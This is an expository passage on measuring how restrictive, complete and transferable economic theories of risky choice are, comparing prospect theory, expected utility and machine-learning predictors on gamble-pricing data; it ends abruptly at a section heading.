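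Selten's measure depends on exact fit, which causes problems for theories with formulas. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* illustrates one problem using two quantities between 0 and 1, such as the prices a person puts on two gambles with a $1 prize. An ordering rule requires the second price to be higher than the first. A checkerboard rule divides the possible pairs of prices into small squares and allows every other square. Both rules allow half of all pairs, so Selten's measure treats them as equally restrictive, even though every possible pair is close to one that the checkerboard allows. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, describes a worse problem. When a formula with three parameters is used to price 25 gambles, it can reach only a thin surface within the space of possible answers. A surface has no volume, so a, the share of possible answers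 the theory allows, is zero for every such formula, however closely it can approach any set of answers.

Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang therefore measure near misses. Their method draws many invented data sets at random, fits the theory to each as well as possible, and compares the remaining error with that of a simple baseline:

restrictiveness = average error of the theory's best fits ÷ average error of the baseline.

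A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory can match any data, and a restrictiveness of 1 means it does no better than the baseline. For the ordering rule, the average distance from a random pair of prices to the nearest allowed pair is about 0.12, while a baseline that always predicts the middle of the square misses by about 0.38. Dividing the first number by the second gives a restrictiveness of about 0.3. The checkerboard's restrictiveness is about 0.02.

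They applied the method to prospect theory and 25 gambles, each with two possible outcomes. Their version has three parameters, which set the curvature of the value function and the curvature and height of the probability weighting function. They generated 1,000 random sets of average certainty equivalents, requiring only that each value lie between the gamble's two prizes and that better gambles have higher values. The baseline predicted that each gamble's certainty equivalent would equal its expected value. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.28, meaning that its error was on average 28% of the baseline's, so it could closely fit most of the generated data. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent, has two parameters and scored 0.47.

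The analyst chooses how to generate the invented data. Prospect theory's score stayed between 0.27 and 0.32 under small changes to the random distribution. But *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) used a continuous range of two-outcome gambles and a different random process, and got 0.123 for the same three-parameter formula. Scores are therefore comparable only within one design, though both studies agree on which parameters add the most flexibility. In the newer study, fixing the height of the probability curve raised restrictiveness from 0.123 to 0.584 with almost no loss of accuracy on real answers, an effect that counting parameters would not have revealed.

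### Two scores for accuracy

Mean squared error is the average of (forecast − outcome)². The log score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Suppose a woman faces the same pair of gambles many times and takes the safer one 70% of the time. The table scores four forecasters who each state a fixed probability that she will choose the safer gamble, counting a safe choice as 1 and a risky one as 0.

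| Forecast probability of the safe choice | Mean squared error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 (her true rate) | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 |

Both scores rank the true rate best, but the log score penalizes overconfidence more. The 0.9 forecast ties with the coin toss on squared error but scores worse on the log score. A forecaster who declared the safe choice certain would get an infinitely bad log score the first time the person choosing took the other gamble.

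Even the forecaster who knows her true rate has a squared error of 0.21, because her choices vary. This is the irreducible error, the lowest that any predictor can achieve. It is irreducible only for someone with the same information. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) gives the example of people who price a gamble differently when its presentation changes. No formula that uses only prizes and probabilities can predict those differences, so predicting them requires measuring something new. Where many people have priced each gamble, the error of a lookup table is a good estimate of the irreducible error. The table predicts that a new person will give the average of the other people's prices for that gamble.

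### Completeness and the equivalent number of observations

Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan use the irreducible error as the top of a scale:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) ÷ (baseline error − irreducible error).

The 0.6 forecast in the table has a completeness of (0.250 − 0.220) ÷ (0.250 − 0.210), or 75%, with the coin toss as the baseline. The log score gives 74%.

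For real certainty equivalents, the 2020 version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* reports squared errors of 98.32 for the baseline of plain averaging, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the lookup table. Prospect theory therefore achieves 34.57 of the lookup table's 36.45 reduction in error, a completeness of 95%. It removes only 35% of the baseline's error, so 95% completeness does not mean 95% accuracy. But a rival formula that also used only prizes and probabilities could remove little more.

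Liang's survey finds that economic models are nearly complete when predicting the prices of gambles with two or three outcomes and known odds, but predict much less accurately than machine learning when the odds are unknown. In one repeated game, a leading model of learning was only about 30% complete.

The equivalent number of observations, which Ido Erev and three colleagues proposed in 2007, expresses accuracy in people. Suppose answers to a gamble vary around their average with variance S². An average of k people's answers misses a new person's answer by S² + S²/k on average, in squared terms: S² because people differ, and S²/k because a small group's average is itself uncertain. If the theory's mean squared error is M, the two are equally accurate when

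k = S² ÷ (M − S²).

Using the lookup table's error in place of S², prospect theory's equivalent number of observations is 61.87 ÷ 1.88, or about 33 people, and plain averaging's is fewer than two. The measure is very sensitive when a theory's error is close to the lookup table's. If prospect theory's error were one point higher, its completeness would drop only to 92%, but its equivalent number would drop to about 21.

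Both results make the theory look better than a stricter test might, because the cross-validation held out answers rather than whole gambles. The analysts had fitted the formula to other people's prices for the same gambles whose prices it then predicted. A theory is most useful for predicting the price of a gamble that nobody has priced yet, which a lookup table cannot do.

### When completeness only reflects flexibility

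A lookup table for 25 gambles would be 100% complete no matter how people answered, so its completeness is no evidence about what they value. General-purpose learning software comes close to this extreme. In tests by Fudenberg and colleagues, two models pretrained on synthetic tables predicted real prices as well as the best versions of prospect theory did, but their restrictiveness was only 0.014 and 0.015.

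Much of prospect theory's 95% score on real data comes from flexibility, since a restrictiveness of 0.28 means that the theory would be about 72% complete on typical invented data. The version with a fixed height is more impressive because it is nearly as complete as the full theory on real prices but removes only about 42% of the baseline's error on the newer study's invented data. That version is very close to the one Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. The objection that prospect theory fits because it could fit anything therefore applies mainly to the three-parameter formula.

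Committing to parameter values also reduces a theory's flexibility. Einsiedler treats the values reported in earlier research as part of each theory, draws parameters from that range, and fits nothing to the data used for scoring. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility, which is less complete when fitted, kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but the ranges of parameter values excluded most of the rest. With its published parameters, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. This supports the advice to register parameter values before an experiment, although about a third of prospect theory's apparent success in these data depended on refitting and is lost without it.

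Restrictiveness can also show how flexible a modelling program is. Fudenberg and colleagues gave real and invented prices to two systems built on the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The first wrote a prediction program in a single attempt, while the second could run code and revise its work. Their completeness on real prices was nearly identical, at 0.988 and 0.989, but restrictiveness was 0.328 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Both systems chose a standard economic formula every time on the real data, but on the invented data the second did so only 10% of the time and otherwise found something else that fitted. A reader who saw only the second system's formula for the real data would greatly underestimate how many other patterns it could have matched.

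### How many mechanisms does risky choice need?

Restrictiveness applies to one formula at a time. *How Many Mechanisms?*, a May 2026 paper by the economist Avner Seror, asks how few simple rules could account for one person's choices. Six of its rules compare gambles by a single feature:

- the worst outcome
- the best outcome
- the most likely outcome
- the most striking contrast between payoffs (salience)
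- the largest gain the person might miss (regret)
- the largest shortfall from the most likely outcome (disappointment)

Two more rules are "take the left option" and "take the right option". None of the eight has a parameter to fit.

The method assigns each choice to one rule that would have recommended it, using as few rules as possible. The index of parsimony is the sum of the squared shares of choices assigned to each rule. If one rule covers 60% of a person's choices and another covers the rest, the index is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A single rule for everything would give 1. Because the rules include picking the left option and picking the right option, anyone who picks the left option 60% of the time scores at least 0.52 whatever her reasons, so only the excess above that minimum counts.

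Seror's main data set covers 686 people who made an average of 517 choices each, with feedback. Their average index was 0.545 and the average floor was 0.517, an excess of 0.028. In two other data sets, the excess was 0.015 and 0.006. No one in the main data set came close to following a single rule. Four rules (salience, most likely outcome, regret and best outcome) recovered about 90% of the excess in people whose choices were not used to select the rules, and salience alone recovered about 40%.

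Seror tested whether standard theories would produce the same pattern by using them to simulate each person's choices. For prospect theory, Seror fitted the parameters to each person separately and simulated 500 records of choices. For 61.5% of people, the actual index was in the top 5% of their simulated scores. For BEAST, the baseline model in the prediction contests that supplied the data, Seror used the published parameter values for everyone, and the figure was 52.9%. These results suggest that choices contain some simple structure that both theories miss.

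The evidence is weaker than those majorities suggest. When the simulation also resampled which problems each person faced, the figure for prospect theory fell from 61.5% to 22.7%. The organisers had selected many of the problems to provoke known anomalies, so it matters whether the result would hold for a different selection. In the smallest data set, only 1.4% of people exceeded what a model with a choice of six reference points would generate. The index shows which rules *could* account for the choices, but people may have used none of them. The study best supports the conclusion that about four rules capture most of a real but small regularity, whose size depends heavily on the problems.

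### Reading the two kinds of measure together

Completeness and restrictiveness are comparable only when the analyst computes both on the same questions, with the same baseline and matching measures of error. A theory's expected completeness on invented data is then roughly one minus its restrictiveness, and the theory deserves credit only for the amount by which its completeness on real data exceeds this figure. The 2020 version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* suggests this difference as one possible summary. The table shows the difference for the published version's results. The last row covers a model of how people play unfamiliar games. It assumes that a player expects the opponent to move at random and tends to choose the option with the highest average payoff, with one parameter for the strength of that tendency.

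| Theory | Complete on real data | Expected on invented data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 95% | 72% | +23 points |
| Disappointment aversion | 27% | 53% | −26 points |
| One-parameter model of play | 73% | 3% | +70 points |

The model of play is less complete than prospect theory, but its success is harder to attribute to flexibility. Disappointment aversion does worse on real people than on invented ones, so its restrictions seem wrong.

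Testers shouldn't choose between theories on the difference alone, because it doesn't show whether a theory scored well through accuracy or through strictness. They can safely discard any theory that a rival beats on both measures for the same questions. For the remaining theories, it is useful to compare how much completeness each extra parameter adds with how much restrictiveness it removes. Neither measure covers how well parameters fitted in one setting predict another, which economists measure separately as transfer error.

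If a theory's restrictiveness is low on the planned questions, the tester should change the questions before collecting data. For example, prospect theory's restrictiveness is 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, 0.57 for a set with three and 0.83 for a set with six. A close fit to the prices of six-outcome gambles would therefore be much stronger evidence for the theory than its 95% fit with two-outcome gambles.

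## Choosing what to hold out

Prospect theory's 95% completeness on two-outcome gambles came from a test that held out only individual answers. A harder test can hold out all of one person's choices, every answer to a particular gamble, or a whole kind of choice (a held-out domain) that the modeller doesn't see until the predictions are fixed. Which model predicts best can depend on what the tester holds out.

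### From random choices to a new area of life

The table ranks six hold-outs, roughly from weakest to strongest. Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model while the modeller is still building it.

| Held out | What a pass shows | How information can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | The model did more than fit noise | The same person's other answers, and other people's answers to the same gamble, stay in the training data |
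| Whole people | The model works for strangers from the same group | Other people's answers to the same gambles stay in the training data |
| New gambles | The model can work out one gamble's price from the prices of others | The training data contain near copies of the test gambles |
| A new structure of task | The parameters describe people and not just one format | The modeller adjusts the theory after seeing results in the new format |
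| A new subject pool | The result is not peculiar to one group or laboratory | Both pools priced the same gambles |
| A new area of life | The theory captures something general about what people value | The modeller picks the reference point after seeing the new choices |

A lookup table of other people's average prices can pass a test that holds out whole people. Holding out gambles prevents this, but it requires many gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced a dataset with more than 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 decision problems, so a tester could set aside thousands of whole problems. A held-out gamble can still be nearly identical to a training gamble, such as a 50% chance of $101 when the training data include a 50% chance of $100. It is safer to split the gambles by family, for example by keeping all gambles with the same pair of prizes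 on the same side of the split.

Testing on a new structure means changing the form of the problem as well as its numbers. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, cite one study that estimated models on games with two moves per player and tested them on games with three. Another study fitted models to choices from four menus and predicted choices from a fifth. Even a change that ought to make no difference can reduce accuracy. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, fitted behavioural models to language models' choices and found that accuracy fell substantially on held-out versions of the same economic problems.

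Leakage can also happen through the settings a modeller chooses before training a machine-learning model, such as the maximum number of questions in a decision tree. If the modeller chooses them by checking scores on the test data, those data have influenced the model. Liang explains that modellers usually avoid this by comparing settings on a separate validation set. That set should differ from the training data in the same way as the test set does. When Andrews and colleagues tuned their machine-learning models by cross-validation within one group of people, the tuned models predicted other groups worse than models with the software's default settings did.

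### The generalisation criterion

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, turned testing under new conditions into a formal procedure:

1. Divide the experimental conditions into a calibration set and a generalisation set.
2. Estimate each model's parameters from the calibration set.
3. Check that the estimates are precise. If they aren't, return to step 1.
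4. Compute each model's predictions for the generalisation set without refitting, and check that the models disagree there. If they don't, return to step 1.
5. Measure how far each model's predictions are from what people chose.
6. Select the model with the smallest error.

The earlier comparison of curved utility with bent probabilities did this on a small scale, using the even-odds gambles for calibration and the 5% and 95% gambles to test generalisation.

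Cross-validation draws both samples from the same conditions, so it becomes less useful as the data become more precise. If 2,000 people answer every question, any two random halves will show almost the same percentages. The model that fits one half better, usually the most complex one, will then almost certainly fit the other half better too. Busemeyer and Wang see cross-validation as complementary to the generalisation criterion, which needs precise data and tests predictions under new conditions. Cross-validation suits small samples and predictions under the same conditions.

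They illustrate the danger with imaginary shoppers, whose chance of buying a product rises with its usefulness along an S-shaped curve. They fitted two models to the lower 70% of the range: a cubic polynomial and a simpler S-shaped curve that was not quite the true one. The cubic fitted better within that range but turns downwards beyond it. Its published coefficients imply that about 39% of shoppers would buy the most useful product, when the true figure is over 99%. The simpler curve also gives over 99%. (The scores printed for this example are less reliable. Two different ways of splitting the range have identical generalisation scores to five decimal places, so at least one set must be a misprint.)

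Their second example concerns risky choice. They fitted a model to the results of an experiment in which students chose between two actions, each of which could gain or lose money. They then used that model to simulate 2,000 choices in each of 29 conditions. They calibrated three rival models on the 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs and tested their predictions on the 12 with large payoffs. The scores measure how much worse each rival did than the model that generated the data, so lower is better. The calibration score also includes Akaike's penalty for extra parameters.

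| Model | Free parameters | Calibration, smaller payoffs | Generalisation, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Overly complex | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Principled | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The six-parameter model has flexible utilities and distorted probabilities, much like prospect theory. It scores best in the calibration stage, even after the penalty, but then finishes last by a huge margin because it lacks a term for variance. In the simulated population, people find it harder to tell two actions apart when the possible outcomes vary more, so raising all the payoffs together pushes their choices towards 50–50. A model without that term normally predicts more lopsided choices as the stakes rise, if larger prizes are worth more.

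The two-parameter model includes the variance term but wrongly assumes that every dollar is worth the same. Its success shows that the criterion can pick out a model with the right principle and the wrong details. Busemeyer and Wang built the variance term into the simulation, so its success is not evidence that real people behave this way.

The criterion also assumes the parameters stay the same in the new conditions. If people become more cautious when stakes are large, a theory with the right equations could fail because its old parameter values no longer apply. Busemeyer and Wang allow a weaker version in which every model gets the same number of newly estimated parameters. Another variant changes the measurement instead of the conditions, for example by estimating parameters from choices and then predicting how long people take to choose.

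They also expect a split designed by a clever researcher to be more revealing than a random one. An algorithm can help design the split. In a study that Liang reviews, researchers trained an algorithm to recognise games in which a simple model of play would predict badly. They then generated new games of that kind and collected fresh data. The model predicted these games poorly, although it had done very well on existing experiments. A hold-out chosen this way is good for finding a model's weaknesses but will understate its average accuracy.

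### Transfer error in 44 groups of people

A single new test may be unusually easy or hard, so Andrews and colleagues ask how a model performs across many possible moves from one domain to another. They compare expected utility and prospect theory with two general machine-learning models trained on choices without an explicit theory of how people choose. One is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts gambles into groups by yes-or-no questions and predicts one price for each group. The other, kernel regression, bases its predictions mostly on the answers to similar gambles.

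In their main analysis, a domain is the data from one subject pool. A researcher fits a model in one domain and uses it in another, and the transfer error is its error there. They report this error in three forms:

- **Raw error** is the typical distance between predicted and actual prices, in dollars (the square root of the mean squared error).
- **Shortfall** is the raw error divided by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted directly to the new domain.
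- **Deterioration** is the raw error divided by the same method's error when fitted directly to the new domain. A value of 1.3 means that using the old parameters made the error 30% larger.

Drawing conclusions about an unobserved domain requires an assumption that connects it to the observed ones. Andrews and colleagues treat the domains as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes the new domain from the others, though the domains can still turn out to be very different. Ordinary cross-validation makes a similar assumption about individual answers, but answers from the same laboratory tend to be more alike than answers from different ones. Treating whole domains as the exchangeable units allows for this similarity. It still assumes there are no predictable differences between domains, such as a trend over time or a habit of running experiments where large effects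 are likely.

The analyst then computes the forecast interval by training a model on each domain and testing it on each of the others. With 44 domains, this gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors.

Its guarantee follows from counting pairs of domains. Adding the unseen domain would make 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs, and exchangeability makes each pair equally likely to be the one the researcher faces. The researcher has already observed 1,892 of them, or 43/45, and at least 90% of the errors from those pairs fall inside the interval. The chance that the new error falls inside is therefore at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. With n domains, r of them used for training, and percentiles τ and 1 − τ as the limits, the chance is at least (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1).

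The data are certainty equivalents for two-outcome gambles, taken from 14 papers. One, a study of risk preferences in 30 countries, supplied 30 of the 44 domains. The smallest domain has 72 answers and the largest 8,906.

Andrews and colleagues first ran tenfold cross-validation within each domain. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. Each theory-free predictor beat both theories in 38 of the 44 domains, though not by much. The order changed when the models had to predict a different domain:

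| Measure | Prospect theory, four parameters | Expected utility | Random forest | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.46–15.99 | 2.56–16.41 | 2.71–31.39 | 2.75–33.62 |
| Shortfall | 1.02–2.62 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–5.33 |
| Deterioration | 1.00–1.82 | 1.00–1.30 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.01–5.29 |

For raw error, the upper bounds of the theory-free predictors' intervals are roughly twice those of the economic models. The intervals overlap, as expected, because they describe how much results vary between pairs of domains, and adding more domains would not remove that variation. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much, and its error was sometimes far larger, up to 32.8 times that of prospect theory.

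Of the two economic theories, prospect theory was clearly better within domains, but across domains its raw errors were about the same as expected utility's, and its upper bounds for shortfall and deterioration were higher. As in Stahl's lottery experiment, extra parameters that improved the fit helped less in predicting later choices.

The intervals leave out the worst cases, where all of these methods can make large errors. The largest raw error for any pair was more than $22,000 for expected utility and more than $42,000 for the random forest, presumably because people in some pools priced gambles with enormous prizes.

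### Why overfitting is not the whole answer

The obvious explanation is that the theory-free predictors learned quirks of the people they were trained on. If one group liked prizes containing a particular digit, a random forest could learn that preference and wrongly apply it to other groups, whereas the two economic theories have no parameter for digits with which to fit it.

Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country study. People in 29 countries priced the same 28 gambles, and people in the other country priced 24 of them. If quirks of the training group were the main problem, the theory-free predictors should have done badly here too. Instead, the intervals for raw error were indistinguishable across all methods, and the gap in the other two measures was much smaller than before.

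They then took the 24 gambles that all the countries shared and treated each gamble as a domain, pooling the answers from every country. A model now had to learn from the prices of one gamble and predict the prices of another. The economic models did far better, by a wider margin than in the main analysis. So for a theory-free predictor, predicting how new people price familiar gambles can be easier than predicting how the same people price new ones. This reverses part of the ranking in the first table, where a new subject pool counts as the stronger hold-out.

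A toy example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose the only training data are that people value a 50% chance of 10, and otherwise nothing, at 3. The utility model gives x dollars a utility of x^(1 − η), apart from constants that don't affect the answer, so η has to satisfy

10 × 0.5^(1/(1 − η)) = 3.

This gives 1 − η = ln 0.5 / ln 0.3 = 0.576, so η is about 0.42. The paper prints 0.64, which would imply a value of about 1.46 instead of 3. A decision tree trained on the same answer predicts 3 for everything.

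If a second group values the same gamble at 4, both models predict 3 and are equally wrong. Now suppose a third group values a different gamble, which pays 20 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 10, at 11. The utility model predicts

(0.1 × 20^0.576 + 0.9 × 10^0.576)^(1/0.576) ≈ 10.9.

The tree still predicts 3, which is less than the smallest amount the gamble can pay. Its squared error is 64, compared with about 0.02 for the utility model.

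The estimated curvature barely affects the utility model's prediction here. The gamble pays at least 10 and is worth 11 on average, so the model would predict something between 10 and 11 for any degree of risk aversion. The prediction depends mainly on the built-in rule that a gamble's price lies between its smallest and largest prizes. A modeller could give the tree that rule by training it to predict what fraction of the way the price lies from the lower prize to the higher one. In the training gamble that is 30%, so the tree would predict 13 for the new gamble, and its squared error would fall from 64 to 4. Andrews and colleagues leave such hybrids of theory and machine learning to future work.

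Similarly, in the test with one gamble per domain, the random forest was bound to do badly because a forest trained on a single gamble can only return about the same number every time. The gap remained with three or five training gambles, but that is still very little data for a flexible model. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that an economic theory is a good substitute for data on gambles unlike those already priced. It doesn't show how a theory-free predictor would do after training on thousands of varied gambles.

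The main comparison also depends heavily on which gambles the training domain contains. Andrews and colleagues predicted the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from the gambles and sample sizes alone, without using people's answers. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than a constant guess. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. In three domains, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the odds changed. When one of those three was the training domain, the random forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times for all other pairs of domains.

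Those three domains account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%. Since the upper bounds in the main table mark off the worst 5% of pairs, much of the twofold gap may come from these three training sets. They don't explain all of it, because the theory-free predictors had higher raw errors at every percentile examined. But "twice as bad" describes the worst pairs, not a typical move from one group to another. The main analysis also mixes two different tests, since 870 of its pairs are between countries in the 30-country study, where the gambles were almost identical.

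The direction of the result held in several checks. When the models trained on three domains instead of one, the theory-free predictors still trailed, but by less. They also transferred worse when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 papers as one domain. This check is important because exchangeability is doubtful when 30 domains share an author team and a set of questions.

Another check relaxes exchangeability and lets the new domain come from a different source. If no data set is more than twice or less than half as likely under the new source, the guarantee for a suitably widened interval is 81%. Prospect theory's worst-case upper bound was never higher than the random forest's, no matter how different the new source was allowed to be. But the worst case for each method may involve a different change in source. A stricter comparison applies the same change to both methods, and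 there prospect theory's advantage in raw error is guaranteed only from about the 95th percentile upwards.

Wu (2026) calls the evidence "suggestive" in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation that includes a later version of the study. That seems fair, because the evidence covers only one type of question and two theory-free predictors. Liang cites a study of cash-transfer programmes in which structured economic models also gave better recommendations for new settings, but thinks researchers need more evidence to know how widely the pattern holds.

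The 86% guarantee does not cover the last row of the first table, because choices about insurance or pensions are not a random draw from the kinds of experiment in these 14 papers. To estimate transfer error between areas of life in the same way, an analyst would need data from many areas and would have to hold out whole areas, not just new groups of people pricing gambles.

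## Expected utility and prospect theory on choices they were not built to explain

Everyone in the 44-domain transfer study priced gambles with two outcomes, the kind Tversky and Kahneman mainly used to set prospect theory's curves in 1992. But prospect theory and expected utility also have implications for gambles with three or more outcomes, and for pairs of gambles that nobody had been offered when the theories appeared. Several researchers have looked for the implications most likely to fail.

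### The two formulas

Under expected utility, a gamble that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on is worth

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The utility function u can take any increasing shape.

Prospect theory replaces u with a value function v for gains and losses, and bends the probabilities with a curve w. With the 1992 median parameters, which the sample preregistration plan used for gains,

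v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss;

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, 0.5^0.61 is 0.655, so the decision weight is 0.655 / 1.310^(1/0.61), or about 0.42. The certainty equivalent C satisfies C^0.88 = 0.42 × 100^0.88, which gives about $37, close to the students' median answer of $36. The same parameters do worse on bets that mix gains and losses. They imply that a person needs a possible win of about $137 to accept an even chance of losing $50, but the typical student asked for only $101.

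Gambles with three outcomes need one more rule. Suppose a gamble pays X with probability p, Y with probability q and otherwise Z, where X is the largest prize and Z the smallest. The cumulative version of 1992 values it at

w(p)v(X) + [w(p + q) − w(p)]v(Y) + [1 − w(p + q)]v(Z).

The weight on Y therefore depends on its rank among the prizes as well as on its probability. In the original 1979 version, Y simply gets w(q). The two versions agree about gambles with two outcomes, but the original can assign a higher value to a worse gamble. With the 1992 curve, a 10% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.19 and is worth about $15. Replacing half of that chance with a 5% chance of $99 makes the gamble slightly worse, but each 5% chance has a weight of 0.13, so the gamble's value rises to about $22. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people notice and discard such inferior options before evaluating the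 rest. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) reports that most economists find that repair unsatisfactory. The cumulative version avoids the problem because the two prizes share the total weight of 0.19, so the value falls by a few cents.

### The evidence that went into each theory

Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early form of expected utility in 1738 to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a game whose average payoff is infinite. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from a short list of axioms. The independence axiom implies that if two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, removing that chance from both should not change which one a person prefers. Choices of this kind were a fair test of the theory because nobody had used them to build it.

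The French economist Maurice Allais published the test in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes in their 1979 paper:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 2,400 for certain (82% chose it) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) |
| Second problem | 34% chance of 2,400 (17%) | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) |

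The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. If the utility of nothing is zero, the majority choice in the first problem implies that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500). The majority choice in the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both. Random mistakes are a poor explanation, because they pull answers towards an even split and shouldn't create large majorities on opposite sides.

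Prospect theory's curve accounts for both problems. Going from certainty to a 99% chance reduces the weight by 0.09, while going from 34% to 33% reduces it by only 0.005. With the 1992 parameters, the theory assigns the higher value to the majority's option each time. But Kahneman and Tversky began their paper with these choices and designed the weights to allow for them, so the theory accommodates the choices rather than predicting them.

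The same is true of many of the findings that made the theory famous. The table sorts the best-known ones by Worrall's test, which is whether anyone needed the finding to settle part of the theory.

| Finding | When researchers reported it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The Allais choices | 1953 | Input |
| The same people buy lottery tickets and insurance | By 1948 | Input |
| Preferences between gambles flip when gains become losses | 1979, in the paper that introduced the theory | Input |
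| The "fourfold pattern": people seek risk with unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it with likely gains and unlikely losses | Choices in 1979, prices in 1992 | Input; the prices also set the 1992 curve |
| The disease problem | 1981 | Prediction, but close to an input |
| Stocks with lottery-like past returns earn less afterwards | 2016 | Prediction |

In the disease problem, 72% of people preferred saving 200 of 600 patients for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When Tversky and Kahneman described the certain option to another group as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Prospect theory implied this reversal, but the 1979 paper already contained a version about money.

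The stock-market result is further from the original data. Bernheim and Sprenger describe how Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang applied the cumulative formula to five years of each stock's monthly returns. Stocks that scored well later earned less, as one would expect if investors had overpaid for a small chance of a large gain.

Large replications don't change this classification. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currencies. The original results held for 94% of the items, usually in a weaker form, and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts replicated. This is strong evidence that the answers the theory was built to fit were not flukes of a few small samples in the 1970s. But it doesn't show that the theory predicts anything else, since any theory built to fit those answers would have passed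 too.

### From two outcomes to three

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu ran a test in 2022 that closely follows Busemeyer and Wang's generalisation criterion. Their data were the prices that 47 people gave for 165 gambles with two outcomes and 37 with three. They estimated each person's parameters from the two-outcome gambles, where the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory coincide, and used those parameters to predict the prices of the three-outcome gambles without refitting.

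One gamble offered a 50% chance of $400, a 40% chance of $200 and a 10% chance of nothing. The median price was $245. The cumulative version of prospect theory predicted $232 and the original version predicted $248, while the gamble's average payoff was $280. The table uses the median prices for all 37 gambles. In the last two rows, a figure of 1 means that predictions were neither too high nor too low overall.

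| | Cumulative version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Predicted relative to actual, worst prize zero | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Predicted relative to actual, worst prize positive | 1.00 | 1.04 |

These results are impressive for parameters carried over to a new structure, although the people and the pricing method stayed the same. They also count against the cumulative version, which was supposed to be the improvement but predicted prices that were too low for 32 of the 37 gambles.

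For individuals, however, the original version's predictions were too high for all 17 people whose weighting curves were unusually elevated. For one of them, it predicted a value of $257 for a gamble whose largest prize was $200. The cumulative version can't predict a value above the largest prize, because its weights always add up to one. Gonzalez and Wu suggest that when the worst prize is zero, people think of the other two as the things they might win and give neither priority. When every prize is positive, people attend to the best and the worst and give the middle one less weight. Gonzalez and Wu call this hypothesis speculative, and they formed it after seeing the results.

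### A choice that the cumulative version forbids

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum looked for choices that no parameter values could reconcile with the cumulative version. One of his recipes starts with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12, and makes two new gambles from it:

- **The better gamble** raises half of the small prize: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12.
- **The worse gamble** lowers a little of the large prize: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12.

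The first gamble is better than the starting point and the second is worse, so expected utility and cumulative prospect theory both predict that people will choose the first. In a 1998 experiment by Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, about 70% of undergraduates chose the second in problems like this.

Birnbaum had derived the violation from a rival model before running the experiment. In the transfer of attention exchange model, each separately listed outcome gets attention according to its probability, and some of that attention moves from better outcomes to worse ones. The better gamble lists two poor outcomes, while the worse gamble lists only one. With parameter values Birnbaum took from earlier data, the better gamble is worth about $46 in the model and the worse one about $63. The model also implies that splitting both gambles into matching pieces will make the mistake disappear, and in that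 format only a small minority still choose the worse gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman could have answered that the gambles make the comparison hard to see. They had published a similar example in 1986 and explained it by how people describe the options to themselves before evaluating them. That may be right, but without a formal theory of how people form these descriptions, a defender can appeal to them whenever a prediction fails. The formula then rules out much less than it seems to.

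### Does a prize's rank change its weight?

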